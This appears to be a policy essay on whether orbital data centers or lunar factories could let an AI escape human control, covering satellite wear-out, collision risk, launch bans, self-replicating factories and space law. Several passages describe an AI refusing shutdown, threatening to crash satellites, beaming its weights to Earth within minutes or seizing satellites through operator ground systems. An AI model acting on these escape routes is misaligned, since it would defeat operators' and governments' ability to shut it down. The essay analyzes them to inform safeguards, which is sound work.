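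Some parts of the MAIM proposal would be easier to carry out in orbit. The proposal recommends putting AI data centers far from cities so that fewer people would die in an attack, and a data-center satellite would have no one aboard. Rivals could also count the satellites, but they still couldn't tell whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to run AI agents designing a more capable model.

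Destroying the satellites might also slow the project without ending it, because frontier training will probably stay on the ground at first and the developer would normally keep a copy of the model weights there. I therefore doubt that anti-satellite weapons alone could deter a government that also had large data centers on Earth.

### Using force against an AI

Deterrence works only on those who can still choose not to act. A government can respond to a threat by cancelling a project, and a company can install an off switch so that nobody has reason to destroy its satellites. Once an AI has escaped their control, threatening the government or company can't make it stop.

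A threat against the AI itself would work only if the AI wanted to keep its satellites and believed that obeying would save them. An AI that expected people to shut it down anyway would have no reason to obey. An AI with copies on Earth would lose little if the satellites were destroyed, and a threat might encourage it to make more copies. An AI that controlled the thrusters could threaten to crash its satellites into others.

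Force could still destroy the hardware, but destroying only some of the satellites would be less effective against an AI than against a company. Losing half its satellites would probably ruin a company, but an AI could keep running on even a few if each held a complete model. Those few might not be able to do much damage, and people could stop launching replacements and wait for the survivors to fail.

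The third premise is therefore partly right about a large fleet that ignores commands and has no timer. A government with today's weapons could destroy some of the satellites within hours. It probably could not destroy all of them quickly without a nuclear burst, and even a burst might take months to do so. A handful of rogue satellites would be much easier to destroy, since the United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed a satellite with a missile.

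### Cutting the power on Earth

A government can shut down a data center on the ground by cutting off its electricity and fuel, but a solar-powered satellite doesn't depend on outside supplies of either. On the ground, the utility can disconnect a one-gigawatt site within minutes. The backup generators usually have fuel for a day or two, and police can stop further deliveries. If the site has its own gas turbines, someone can close the pipeline. These steps require no weapons and leave no debris, and the owner can have the power back as soon as the government is satisfied.

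A foreign government has no such access to a data center on the ground. To stop one in China by force, the United States would have to attack Chinese territory, which would probably kill people and might start a war. Attacking Chinese satellites would also be an act of force, and China might retaliate, but it could be done without killing anyone. Moving AI to orbit would take away the operator's own government's easiest way to stop the machines, but rival governments might be more willing to attack them there.

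## How long orbital computers would last without resupply

The fourth premise is that machines in space could last without support from Earth. Orbital data centers can't make their own replacements, so for satellites alone the premise depends on how quickly they wear out.

Suppose one gigawatt of computing is running on 5,714 satellites of Starmind's planned size, each with about 70 processors, for a total of 400,000. Then all launches stop and ground stations stop transmitting. Nobody attacks the satellites, and they have no dead man's switch.

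### The first weeks

The fleet immediately stops receiving customer requests and earning money, though its chips can still run whatever is in their memory. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, recommends giving such systems a separate slow link for emergency commands and designing them to survive for days without their main link to the ground, which is much easier than surviving for years.

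The satellites also stop receiving collision warnings, which rely heavily on tracking from the ground. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes across the fleet. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An Orbital House of Cards* how soon two objects would come close enough to collide if every satellite in low orbit stopped maneuvering. The expected time fell from 164 days in January 2018 to 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026.

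These figures are for the first possible collision anywhere in low orbit, which includes two satellites passing within 10 meters of each other. An individual satellite would usually last far longer. The paper's figures for the densest Starlink layer imply that each satellite there would pass that close to another about once every 50 years.

Data-center satellites would be at greater risk because they are larger. The danger to each one grows with the number of satellites nearby and roughly with the square of their width. If all 5,714 satellites shared a layer 30 kilometers thick, each could expect a possible collision about every six years. With 100,000 satellites in the same layer, each could expect about three a year.

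These estimates assume that the satellites' positions are random. Operators normally arrange a constellation so that its satellites stay a safe distance apart, and *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) assumes that this prevents most of the dangerous encounters between them. Without further maneuvers, the arrangement would gradually break down. Collisions might therefore destroy a very large constellation well before its chips wore out, unless its satellites could keep steering without help from the ground.

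### Chip failures

Forethought assumes that an orbital data center loses 9 percent of its remaining computing power each year. At that rate, 62 percent would be left after five years, half after about seven, and a tenth after about 24.

The 9 percent figure comes from Meta's ground-based cluster of 16,384 H100 chips, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At that rate, a year's failures would equal about 17 percent of the number of chips. The 9 percent figure presumably counts only failures of the chips themselves. Meta's technicians could replace a broken part within hours, but a part that broke in orbit would stay broken.

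Nobody knows how often chips would fail in orbit. They would avoid dust and humidity there, but they have to survive the vibration of launch and then years of radiation. A single particle can cause a short circuit that destroys a chip. Turyshev warns that failure records from the ground do not apply directly to space.

A whole satellite can also fail, for example if debris punctures an undivided coolant loop. In Turyshev's example, a 5-kilowatt computing module that loses its coolant heats up by 25 degrees, its entire safety margin, in about a minute. His target for a 100-kilowatt satellite is a 1 to 3 percent chance of complete loss each year, though one example in his earlier study uses 10 percent.

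| Annual losses | Computing left after 5 years | Half left after | A tenth left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of chips | 62% | 7.3 years | 24 years |
| 9% of chips, 3% of satellites | 54% | 5.6 years | 18 years |
| 9% of chips, 10% of satellites | 37% | 3.5 years | 12 years |
| 17% of chips | 39% | 3.7 years | 12 years |

The fleet's total computing power matters less to an AI that needs only a few working chips. If a model needs eight chips and a satellite starts with 70, losing 9 percent of them each year, the average satellite could run the model for about 23 years. Another part of the satellite would probably fail before then.

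### Solar panels and radiation

Forethought expects the cheap silicon cells used on Starlink satellites to lose about 8 percent of their output each year, leaving 66 percent after five years. Its design therefore uses panels 1.52 times the size needed at launch, so they still supply full power at the end of the fifth year.

After that, the panels can no longer power all the original chips, but many of those chips have failed by then. At ten years, the panels supply 66 percent of the original power, and only 39 percent of the chips still work. Solar decay would therefore add little to the loss of computing power. It would matter more if designers launched smaller panels to save weight, an option Forethought mentions.

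A designer who wanted the satellites to last could also buy better solar cells. Those on the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3 lost only about 0.18 percent of their power a year. Such cells cost $50 to $100 per watt, versus 20 to 50 cents for silicon, and a company that expects to replace its chips after five years has no reason to pay for them.

Forethought estimates that a shielded chip receives 1,000 to 2,000 rads of radiation a year at 800 kilometers, roughly ten times as much as at 550. At the higher altitude, Google's chip would take one or two years, instead of about 13, to reach the dose at which its memory first became irregular in tests. Since it survived much larger doses in those tests, it might keep working there for another decade with more memory errors.

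### Thrusters, pointing and air drag

Starlink's thrusters are rated for five years, though some may last longer. A 7.2-tonne satellite at 500 kilometers could easily carry enough propellant for 20 years. With ordinary drag, it would need a boost of about 14 meters per second each year to stay in orbit, which an efficient electric thruster could provide with about 4 kilograms of propellant.

The satellite also has to keep its panels facing the Sun, which it does mainly with spinning wheels. Pointing systems account for roughly a fifth of spacecraft failures, according to Forethought, but good wheels can last 15 years. If the wheels fail and the satellite starts to tumble, it loses most of its power and its chips may shut down.

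Once the thrusters stop, air drag slowly brings the satellite down. For a nearly circular orbit, the rate at which it loses altitude is

C × (A/m) × ρ × √(μa)

where C is the drag coefficient, about 2.2, A is the area facing the direction of travel, m is the satellite's mass, ρ is the density of the air, μ is the Earth's gravitational constant and a is the distance from the center of the Earth. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026) assumes that a typical satellite has 0.01 square meters of area for each kilogram. At 500 kilometers, the density averages about 7 × 10⁻¹³ kilograms per cubic meter, so the satellite sinks by about 25 kilometers in the first year, then faster as the air thickens.

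A Starmind satellite would be much lighter for its size, so it would fall more than five times as fast. It would have 800 square meters of panels and radiators and a mass of 7.2 tonnes, giving it an average cross-section of about 0.056 square meters per kilogram while tumbling. The table uses average air densities to estimate how long each would stay up.

| Starting altitude | Typical satellite | Tumbling Starmind satellite |
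|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 2 years | 5 months |
| 600 km | 12 years | 2 years |
| 686 km | 40 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 km | more than 1,000 years | 200 years |

The shorter times are especially uncertain, because the air at 500 kilometers can be about ten times as dense at the peak of the 11-year solar cycle as at its low point. Solar storms also increase drag for a few days at a time. During one in May 2024, nearly half the active satellites in low orbit maneuvered to maintain their altitude.

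A data center that kept its panels facing the Sun would fall more slowly than one that tumbled. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the Sun is off to one side of the satellite's path, so the panels meet the air almost edge-on. The satellite's lifetime would probably be between those in the two columns.

Starmind's approved altitudes include two bands below 600 kilometers and four that start at 686 kilometers or higher, according to GeekRadar. In the lower bands, drag would pull most satellites out of orbit within a few years of their thrusters failing. In the upper bands, the computers would probably fail long before the satellites fell, leaving inoperative satellites in orbit for between a few years and centuries.

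The FCC normally expects satellites in this region to reenter within five years of finishing their missions. Even the lowest of the upper bands is too high to guarantee reentry in that time without working thrusters. Keeping AI satellites below 600 kilometers would therefore limit how long they could stay up without human help, and the limit would not depend on software. The FCC could consider this when it reviews SpaceX's disposal plans for the upper bands.

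### What an AI on board could do for itself

An AI with access to the flight computers could take over much of the routine work, including managing power, cooling the chips and moving programs off damaged hardware. Turyshev already assigns most of these jobs to automatic software, with engineers on the ground as backup.

It could also prevent many collisions. The satellites could find their own positions from GPS signals, which are open to anyone with a receiver, and share them over inter-satellite links. Tracking debris would be harder without radar. The star cameras that satellites use for pointing can also detect passing objects, so a large fleet could keep a rough catalog of them. The catalog would miss many small fragments.

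A capable AI could probably repair some of its own software. But a well-designed satellite accepts only software signed with a key that the operator can keep on the ground. A bad update would also be more dangerous than usual, because engineers could no longer restore a working version. One mistake sent to every satellite could disable the whole fleet.

The AI would not need customers to stay running, since sunlight costs nothing. But without customers or a link to Earth, it couldn't pay anyone to help it, and it couldn't make new chips however much computing it had. Repair robots would help for a while. Turyshev's design includes robots and a stock of spare parts sized for deliveries every six months. Turyshev expects about 70 unplanned or wear-related replacements a year per megawatt, or about seven for a 100-kilowatt satellite. After the spares ran out, robots could take working parts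 from dead satellites, but this would only slow the fleet's decline.

Turyshev's design also needs 5.3 to 9 tonnes of supplies per megawatt each year. Supplying one gigawatt would take 35 to 60 Starship flights a year. Much of the cargo would replace outdated equipment that still worked, so a fleet that only had to keep running would need less. It would still need chips and other parts that nobody can yet make off Earth.

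### What a launch ban would achieve

Governments could use this dependence to control a constellation by banning new launches for it. A ban would be easy to monitor because early-warning satellites can detect the heat of a large rocket launch. It would be most effective against an operator that was avoiding regulation, since a company planning to replace its satellites every five years would see its business shrink. SpaceX retired 260 Starlink satellites in six months, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Controlled-Deorbit Report Discloses Decommissioning of 260 Starlink Satellites Over Six Months* (2026).

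Every country with large rockets would have to join a launch ban, or an operator could buy launches from one that refused. A ban on all launches would also prevent governments from replacing weather and navigation satellites, or from sending up spacecraft to disable the rogue fleet. A ban on launching only data centers would cause much less harm, but inspectors would have to check what each rocket was carrying.

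The ban would not immediately affect the computers already in orbit. If 9 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, the one-gigawatt fleet would still have about 250,000 working chips after five years, 15 times as many as Meta's cluster. After 24 years it would have about 40,000, if the satellites survived that long.

The fleet would quickly fall behind computers on Earth. If chips improve as quickly as Forethought expects, after five years new ones could match the fleet's remaining output with about 6 to 12 percent of its original power. The fleet would then matter much less in a competition between AI projects, but it could still run the models it already had.

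Several years would be more than enough for an AI with a working link to Earth to do serious harm. It could copy itself to other computers or carry out cyberattacks within hours or days, and a launch ban would not stop it. The government would first have to shut down the chips or cut their links. A ban could then keep the fleet from growing while people waited for the existing satellites to fail.

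An isolated AI would have little effect on Earth, but somebody might restore contact. Governments would have to prevent this for as long as any satellite with a usable model kept running, which could be ten years or more in higher orbits.

The fourth premise is therefore false if it means that satellites could support an AI indefinitely. They could support one for several years, or perhaps two decades if the fleet were built to last. That would be long enough for an AI that could still act on Earth, but one that planned to outlast its human opponents would need a source of new hardware in space.

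## Remote mining and off-world manufacturing

Orbital data centers wear out because nobody can make their spare parts in space. Machines on the Moon or an asteroid would have raw material within reach, so they are a stronger case for the fourth premise, that an AI's hardware could last without Earth. But they would have to mine and refine that material and manufacture all their own parts, including computer chips, with very little human help.

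### Why distance forces autonomy

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits. An operator on Earth sees what a machine was doing when the signal left, and the operator's reply takes just as long to get back. A vehicle moving toward a hole at 10 centimeters per second would travel 26 centimeters on the Moon, or 264 meters on Mars at its farthest, between the moment its camera records the hole and the arrival of a stop command.

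People on Earth can steer machines on the Moon, though awkwardly. In the 1970s, Soviet crews in Crimea drove two Lunokhod rovers across the lunar surface. For finer work, such as screwing parts together, *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the operator work in a simulated copy of the site while the robot imitates the operator's movements as well as it can.

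The signal delay between Earth and Mars rules out "joy-sticking" a rover, as NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* puts it. Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* explains that operators send a plan and see only later what the rover did. For 28 years, human planners have drawn each rover's route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart. On December 8 and 10, 2025, the AI model Claude planned Perseverance's route for the first time, covering about 400 meters through a field of rocks.

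Running a mine would require far more decisions than driving a rover a few hundred meters in a day. *Space AI* argues that purely manual control is inadequate for many future missions. People on Earth could still choose a mine's goals, set limits, reject a plan before it started and order the machines to stop. But they couldn't steer the machines, and approving each movement would bring work almost to a halt. About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and NASA stops sending commands for around two weeks. A Martian factory would have to run on its own during that time or shut down beforehand.

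### What people have mined and made so far

Astronauts and robots have brought back the following amounts of material from the Moon and asteroids.

| Source | Missions | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | Apollo, 1969–1972 | 382 kg |
| Moon | Soviet Luna probes, 1970–1976 | about 0.3 kg |
| Moon | China's Chang'e 5 and 6, 2020 and 2024 | 3.7 kg |
| Asteroid Itokawa | Japan's Hayabusa, 2010 | less than 0.001 g |
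| Asteroid Ryugu | Japan's Hayabusa2, 2020 | 5.4 g |
| Asteroid Bennu | NASA's OSIRIS-REx, 2023 | 121.6 g |

Robots account for about 4 kilograms of the material brought back to Earth from space. OSIRIS-REx cost almost $1.2 billion, or nearly $10 million per gram returned, but it was a science mission, and a mining company would design its missions very differently.

Only one machine has made a useful product from local material on another planet. MOXIE, an instrument on the Perseverance rover, split carbon dioxide from the Martian air to make oxygen. It ran 16 times between 2021 and 2023 and produced 122 grams, which an astronaut would breathe in about three and a half hours. The experiment showed that the process works on Mars, but at far below industrial scale.

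Private mining companies have done worse. Planetary Resources and Deep Space Industries raised money for asteroid mining in the 2010s, but other companies bought both before either reached an asteroid. A later company, AstroForge, launched a small test refinery in 2023 but couldn't get it working. In 2025 it sent a probe to fly past an asteroid and lost contact soon after launch. A NASA drill reached the Moon in March 2025, but its lander fell on its side, so the drill couldn't dig into the ground.

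Manufacturing in orbit is further along, because the raw material comes from Earth. The company Varda, whose drug-making capsule waited months for permission to land, had brought back three capsules by May 2025 and has launched more since. In 2024 a machine on the International Space Station drew more than 11 kilometers of optical fiber. These businesses use weightlessness to make small, valuable products. They don't make their own equipment, so production would stop as soon as deliveries from Earth stopped.

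### SpaceX's plan for factories on the Moon

SpaceX published the most ambitious plan in May 2026 in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The company intends to make large AI satellites in factories on the Moon. Gerut (2026), in *‘Pure insanity’*, reports that SpaceX would extract aluminum, titanium and silicon from regolith, the Moon's dusty surface layer. SpaceQ's *Scaling its orbital data centre* reports that the factories would make the heavy parts, mainly solar arrays and radiators, while the chips would "initially" come from Earth.

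The reason for going to the Moon is the amount of hardware needed. SpaceX eventually wants more than a terawatt of computing in space. At 41 kilograms per kilowatt, the hardware for one terawatt would weigh 41 million tonnes. Musk hopes that Starship will one day lift a million tonnes a year, and even at that rate, launching the hardware from Earth would take 41 years.

Leaving the Moon also takes less energy. A payload has to reach 2.4 kilometers per second to escape the Moon and 11.2 to escape Earth, and energy rises with the square of speed, so escaping Earth takes about 22 times as much. SpaceX wants to launch satellites from the Moon without rockets, using an electromagnetic track called a mass driver. If a satellite could withstand an acceleration of ten times Earth's gravity, the track would need to be about 29 kilometers long. In *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite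 factories on the moon*, the construction scientist Patrick Suermann says the fuel saved would probably make a lunar factory worthwhile. But fuel is a small part of what a rocket launch costs today, so whether the factory would save money depends much more on how cheaply SpaceX could build and run it.

Musk told investors in August 2026 that the factories would come "faster than you think", but Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that a company filing warned investors that the technologies were unproven and the projects might never be profitable. Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX engineer whose company Astrolab builds lunar rovers, told Gerut that lunar dust is abrasive, electrically charged and clings to solar panels. A machine can be far below freezing on one side and above the boiling point of water on the other. Most of the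 Moon is also dark for two weeks at a time, so a factory would need nuclear power, enormous batteries or a site near the poles, where some peaks are sunlit for most of the month.

No company has started building such a factory. Starship would have to refuel in orbit from tanker flights before it could carry heavy cargo to the Moon, and SpaceX did not attempt refueling on either of the rocket's first two orbital flights. NASA is paying for some of the groundwork. On November 7, 2026, it chose eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete for up to $10 billion in lunar deliveries. It also plans to build up power, cargo transport and communications on the Moon between 2029 and 2032, according to *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

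Other companies have narrower plans. Interlune wants to mine helium-3, a rare gas useful for cooling quantum computers. Its chief executive welcomes SpaceX's plan and mentions a $300 million helium-3 sale in *Commercial Space Is Humming Along. Let’s Get Ready For Hyperdrive* (Meyerson, 2026), though the company has not yet mined any on the Moon. Blue Origin has made solar cells on Earth from imitation lunar soil. This is probably the most relevant result so far, because solar panels are among the heaviest parts of an orbital data center.

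### How engineers measure closure

A factory's closure is the share of its own parts, by mass or by kind, that it can make from local materials. A factory with 100 percent closure could copy itself using only local materials and sunlight. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, is the standard treatment.

The study separates three requirements: the factory must be able to make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them quickly enough. The first can fail because of the machines needed to make a part. A bearing, for example, requires a grinding machine, which contains parts that the factory may not be able to make. The list of required parts eventually ends if each part adds, on average, fewer than one new part; otherwise it never ends. The study expressed confidence that the list would end, because human industry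 as a whole makes all its own machines, but left open how small an industry could be and still do this.

The factory must also find every element it needs. For each one, the study calculates how many kilograms of soil the factory has to process to make one kilogram of machinery:

R = O ÷ (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the finished machine, I its share of the soil and E the fraction that the refinery recovers, which the study puts at 0.93. Aluminum makes up 6.8 percent of the soil in the Moon's dark plains. A machine that is 30 percent aluminum therefore needs 0.30 ÷ (0.93 × 0.068), or about 5 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a machine that is just 1 percent copper needs almost 750 kilograms.

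The last few percent are therefore by far the hardest to achieve. In the study's three sample designs, processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery was enough for 90 percent closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements and 2,984 for one that used 84. The team suggested that importing the final 5 to 10 percent might be cheaper. Engineers had nicknamed these imports "vitamin parts", meaning light, intricate items such as electronics, bearings and precision instruments.

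### NASA's self-replicating factory

The 1980 team designed its factory around a "seed" of 100 tons that would land on the Moon and unpack itself. Robots would first set up radio beacons for navigation. Others would level the ground, and five paving robots would melt soil into slabs for a floor 120 meters across. One section of the factory would extract elements, another would turn them into parts, and a third would assemble the parts into machines, all under a roof of solar cells. The seed would take a year to set up and could then make 100 tons of its own components each working year.

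If every factory built one copy of itself a year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, producing 51,200 tons a year. If the factories cooperated on each copy, there could be more than 12,000, producing over a million tons a year. The team's table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the Sun shines only half the time, so this growth would take about 20 years. These totals are large mainly because the team assumed that the number of factories would double every working year, but it had not designed the machines in enough detail to know whether they could achieve that.

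The team intended people on Earth to stay in charge. They described the factory as "remotely controlled" and reprogrammable, and one of the two designs had a central computer whose commands could be "overridden at any time by external means". Each new factory would receive its instructions from an existing one, so a fault in those instructions, or in the override, could spread to every copy.

The study recommended that NASA have such a factory running early in the 21st century. The agency never built one.

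### A smaller start

The model that Metzger and colleagues first published in 2013 is meant to avoid landing a complete factory. The first shipment weighs only 7.7 tonnes and can't copy itself. It consists of five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. This equipment makes a second generation that is cruder and 2.5 times as heavy, because its metals are poor. Each later generation makes more advanced equipment, and whatever the site can't yet produce comes from Earth.

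| Generation | What still comes from Earth | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete machines | People, by remote control |
| 2 | Boxes of electronics | People, by remote control |
| 3 | Chips | People, with experiments in autonomy |
| 4 | Chips | Robots under close supervision |
| 5 | A few electronic parts | Robots under loose supervision |
| 6 | Nothing | Robots, almost entirely |

In the cheapest case, Earth sends 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and the industry ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In a faster case, 41 tonnes from Earth grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes, with up to 100,000 robots. The paper calls its assessment very rough and leaves out the costs of developing the technology and paying the remote operators.

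The result depends heavily on the speed of the printers. The authors assume each can make half a kilogram of parts per hour. Commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms per hour, and at that speed a generation could take ten years instead of two. The authors expect robots to close the gap by printing molds and casting parts in them. Sunlight matters almost as much. When they reduced working time from 70 to 40 percent of the month, the industry's growth fell by more than a factor of ten.

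In the table, human supervision loosens in the same generation that starts making its own chips, so people would give up two kinds of control at about the same time. This sequence was chosen because remote operators are expensive and can't run machines in the asteroid belt. A government could keep close supervision for longer if it accepted slower growth.

### Why 95 percent closure is not enough

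The electronics in Metzger's first shipment weigh about 390 kilograms out of 7,675, or 5 percent. If a later factory had the same mass and proportions and could make everything else from lunar soil, its closure by mass would be 95 percent, but each copy would still need about 390 kilograms of electronics from Earth.

If the number of factories doubles every year, one new factory needs electronics in the first year, and 512 new factories need a total of 200 tonnes of electronics in the tenth. If deliveries then stop, the 1,024 factories can still make frames, pipes and solar panels, but they can't complete any new robots, so their growth stops entirely rather than falling by 5 percent.

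A factory that stayed small would be much harder to shut down by stopping deliveries. If its electronics failed at the 9 percent a year that Forethought assumes for chips in orbit, a factory of this size would need only about 35 kilograms of replacements a year, so a tonne of spares could last almost three decades if they kept well in storage. Governments relying on stopping deliveries would therefore also have to limit each site's stockpile of spares.

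An AI would need chips to run on as well as spares for the factory. A lunar factory that made solar panels and radiators could repair everything on an orbital data center except its processors.

### Why chips come last

Silicon makes up a fifth of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, but chips need it in an extremely pure form. Blue Origin has reported making 99.999 percent pure silicon from imitation lunar soil. That is good enough for solar cells, but chipmakers use silicon with about a millionth as much impurity.

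A chip factory then builds the circuits in layers. For each layer, machines coat the silicon disc with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch away the exposed areas and deposit new material. An advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps over about three months, and a speck of dust or a trace of the wrong chemical at any step can ruin it. The factory also uses ultrapure water, solvents and dozens of special gases. Many of these contain hydrogen, carbon or fluorine, which are scarce in ordinary lunar soil. Metzger and colleagues expect to get hydrogen and carbon from ice near the poles.

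The projection step is the hardest. The machines that make the most advanced chips drop 50,000 beads of molten tin every second and vaporize each one with a laser to produce extreme ultraviolet light. They focus this light with some of the smoothest mirrors ever made. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all of these machines, using parts from thousands of suppliers. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and weighs about 180 tonnes, which is more than the entire NASA seed and 23 times as much as Metzger's first shipment. To reach full closure, a lunar industry would have to reproduce the suppliers' factories as well as ASML's.

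Metzger and colleagues answer that lunar chips don't need to be that good, because robots and refineries can run on simple processors made with older, much lighter equipment. This is a fair reply for a factory but not for a data center. Intel's first Pentium processor, from 1993, had 3.1 million transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion. A lunar industry making chips at that 1993 level could control its own mines, but it would need about 26,000 of them to match the transistor count of one H100. It might therefore become self-sufficient in industry decades before it could make its own AI chips.

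Companies also have little commercial reason to make advanced chips on the Moon. A processor that weighs a few kilograms can sell for tens of thousands of dollars, which easily covers the cost of launching it, especially if Starship makes launches cheap. Metzger's team thought companies would have to make chips there because launching them would become prohibitively expensive as the industry grew. Even on Earth, SpaceX and Tesla's planned joint chip factory was in "very early stages" in May 2026, with no binding commitments, according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026).

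### Could advanced AI shorten the timeline?

The estimates so far assume that people do most of the engineering. Metzger and colleagues consider robot skill the main limit on lunar industry and expect it to improve gradually until 2050. If AI improved it much faster, the early generations of lunar industry would not need the large workforce of remote operators they envisage. AI could also do the design work. The NASA team found its own method for closing the gaps in a factory "cumbersome", because every machine added to fill one gap could open others. A system that could test millions of designs in simulation might find a factory that used fewer elements and simpler parts, or even a way to make chips without machines like ASML's.

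Simulation can't replace all the physical work. Equipment has to travel to the Moon, survive the dust and cold, and run long enough for its faults to appear. If the program would take 30 years, half spent on design and programming and half on building and testing, an AI that did the first half ten times as fast would reduce the total to 16.5 years. Even an AI that did it instantly could not get below 15. Metzger's model also implies a minimum time. Going from the first generation to the sixth takes six steps, counting an intermediate one, and at two years each they would take 12 years however good the designs are.

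An AI might lower this floor by landing far more equipment at the start. Sending 1,000 tonnes of advanced machinery would skip the crude early generations, but it would require many large launches from Earth, which governments could see and stop. A lunar industry built this way would depend on Earth for less time, but more heavily during that time.

If the first industrial equipment arrives around 2030 and growth takes the 12 to 20 years in Metzger's model, a lunar industry would become independent between about 2042 and 2050. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), a follow-up to the model, also gives a timeline of several decades. Both estimates look optimistic for advanced chips if people do the engineering, but could be too slow if AI does it. Physics doesn't rule out a fully self-sufficient site. The fourth premise is false today and very probably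 will be throughout the 2030s, but rapid progress in AI would change it more than any other premise.

### Who owns what a machine digs up

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars territorial claims but does not mention material removed from the Moon or an asteroid, which governments treat as property in practice. The United States, Russia, China and Japan keep the samples they have collected, and in 2018 three specks of Soviet Moon rock sold at auction for $855,000. Lawyers disagree about whether a company that removed thousands of tonnes would likewise own them.

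In 2015 the United States passed the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell resources they extract in space, as long as they comply with the country's international obligations. The act also states that the United States is not claiming any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from several companies, one of them for $1, mainly to set a precedent. Two attempts to collect the soil failed in 2025, when one lander tipped over and another crashed.

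The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States proposed in 2020, also affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II. They provide for "safety zones", areas around a site where other countries should give notice before operating. At least 60 countries have signed, but China and Russia have not.

The 1979 Moon Agreement takes nearly the opposite position. It calls the Moon's resources "the common heritage of mankind", bars anyone from owning them while they are still in the ground, and commits its members to set up an international system to manage them when mining is about to become feasible. Only 17 countries belong to it, none of them a major space power, and Saudi Arabia left in 2024.

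A working group of the UN's space committee has been seeking agreement on space resource activities since 2022. It is drafting recommended principles and is due to finish in 2027. Like the Accords, the principles would not be binding.

### Whether anyone has to supervise the machines

None of these rules requires a person to supervise an autonomous mine. A government could meet its duty of supervision under the Outer Space Treaty even if no one watched the robots or could stop them. The 2015 American law grants property rights but sets no standards for operating a mine. The Accords call for information about where and how a site will operate, which would help other countries avoid it or decide whether to use their right to visit under Article XII of the treaty.

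Property rights are also a poor way to control a self-sufficient factory. They matter when a company wants to sell what it has mined, because buyers and banks need to know who owns it. A factory that used all its ore to build more of itself would not need buyers. If it kept running after its company closed, it would have no legal right to the ore, but nobody would be on the Moon to enforce the law.

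Machines built on the Moon would raise a further legal problem because the space registers list objects that states launch, and a robot assembled from lunar metal has never been launched. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty mentions objects "constructed on a celestial body", but only in its rule on ownership. A sensible government would treat such a robot like the factory that made it. Otherwise, its register might list the 100-ton seed factory but none of the thousands of machines that came from it.

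A license could deal with most of this before the first landing. It could require the operator to register every machine the factory makes and to get approval from Earth before each round of copying. A signal delay of 1.3 seconds, or even 22 minutes, wouldn't matter for a decision made once a year. The government could also require that new machines work only with controllers sent from Earth. This would deliberately keep closure below 100 percent and add a few hundred kilograms of cargo per factory.

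## What an AI would gain from space compared with staying on Earth

A lunar factory that needed nothing from Earth would make an excellent refuge for an AI, but nobody can build one yet. For now, the fifth premise has to hold for the satellites that companies may launch in the next decade. These satellites wear out without supplies and are easy to find by radar. They would be worth escaping to only if they offered an AI more than the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips already on the ground.

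What an AI would gain from space depends on where it starts and who is trying to escape oversight. An AI running in orbit could stop obeying its operator, an AI on Earth could take control of satellites, or a company could use its own satellites to continue a project its government had ordered it to stop.

### An AI in orbit that stops obeying

Suppose a capable model runs on a fleet of data-center satellites and does not stop when instructed. It would remain out of control and dangerous only if every condition in this table held.

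| Condition | Earlier finding |
|---|---|
| The satellites can run a very capable model | One Starmind satellite would hold about 70 processors, enough for a very large model, and the first may fly in 2027 or 2028 |
| The operator can't cut the power | A command decoder wired directly to the power switch doesn't depend on the AI, but designers might leave it out |
| No timer turns off the chips | Current rules don't require one |
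| Nobody destroys the satellites | Four countries have each shot down a satellite, but a large fleet would take far longer |
| The hardware lasts | It would probably work for several years |
| The AI can still communicate with Earth | The operator controls most of the links |

The operator can settle the second and third conditions before launch. A single rogue satellite would probably fail the last one. A laser link works only if the receiver keeps its telescope pointed at the sender, so an operator that still controlled its ground stations and the neighboring satellites could command them all not to link with it. The rogue satellite could then compute for years without affecting anything. Losing control of the whole fleet at once would be much more serious, and could happen if the same model managed every satellite and the connections to the ground.

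An AI that kept a fast link to Earth would have little reason to stay in orbit. Turyshev's laser downlink averages 26 gigabits per second. At that speed, a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, could reach the ground in about five minutes and then copy itself to other computers. Finishing the transfer before anyone cut the link would matter more than how many years the satellite's hardware could last.

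### An AI on Earth that takes over satellites

To take over satellites, an AI on the ground would have to get into an operator's control systems, make the satellites accept its commands, and stop the operator's engineers from regaining control. Intruders got into a satellite company's ground systems in the 2022 attack on Viasat, but they disabled customers' modems and did not interfere with the satellite. Authentication codes protect satellites, but much less if the intruder controls the equipment that produces the codes. Keeping control would be harder than gaining it because the engineers have physical access to the control center and can disconnect computers that the AI can reach only over a network.

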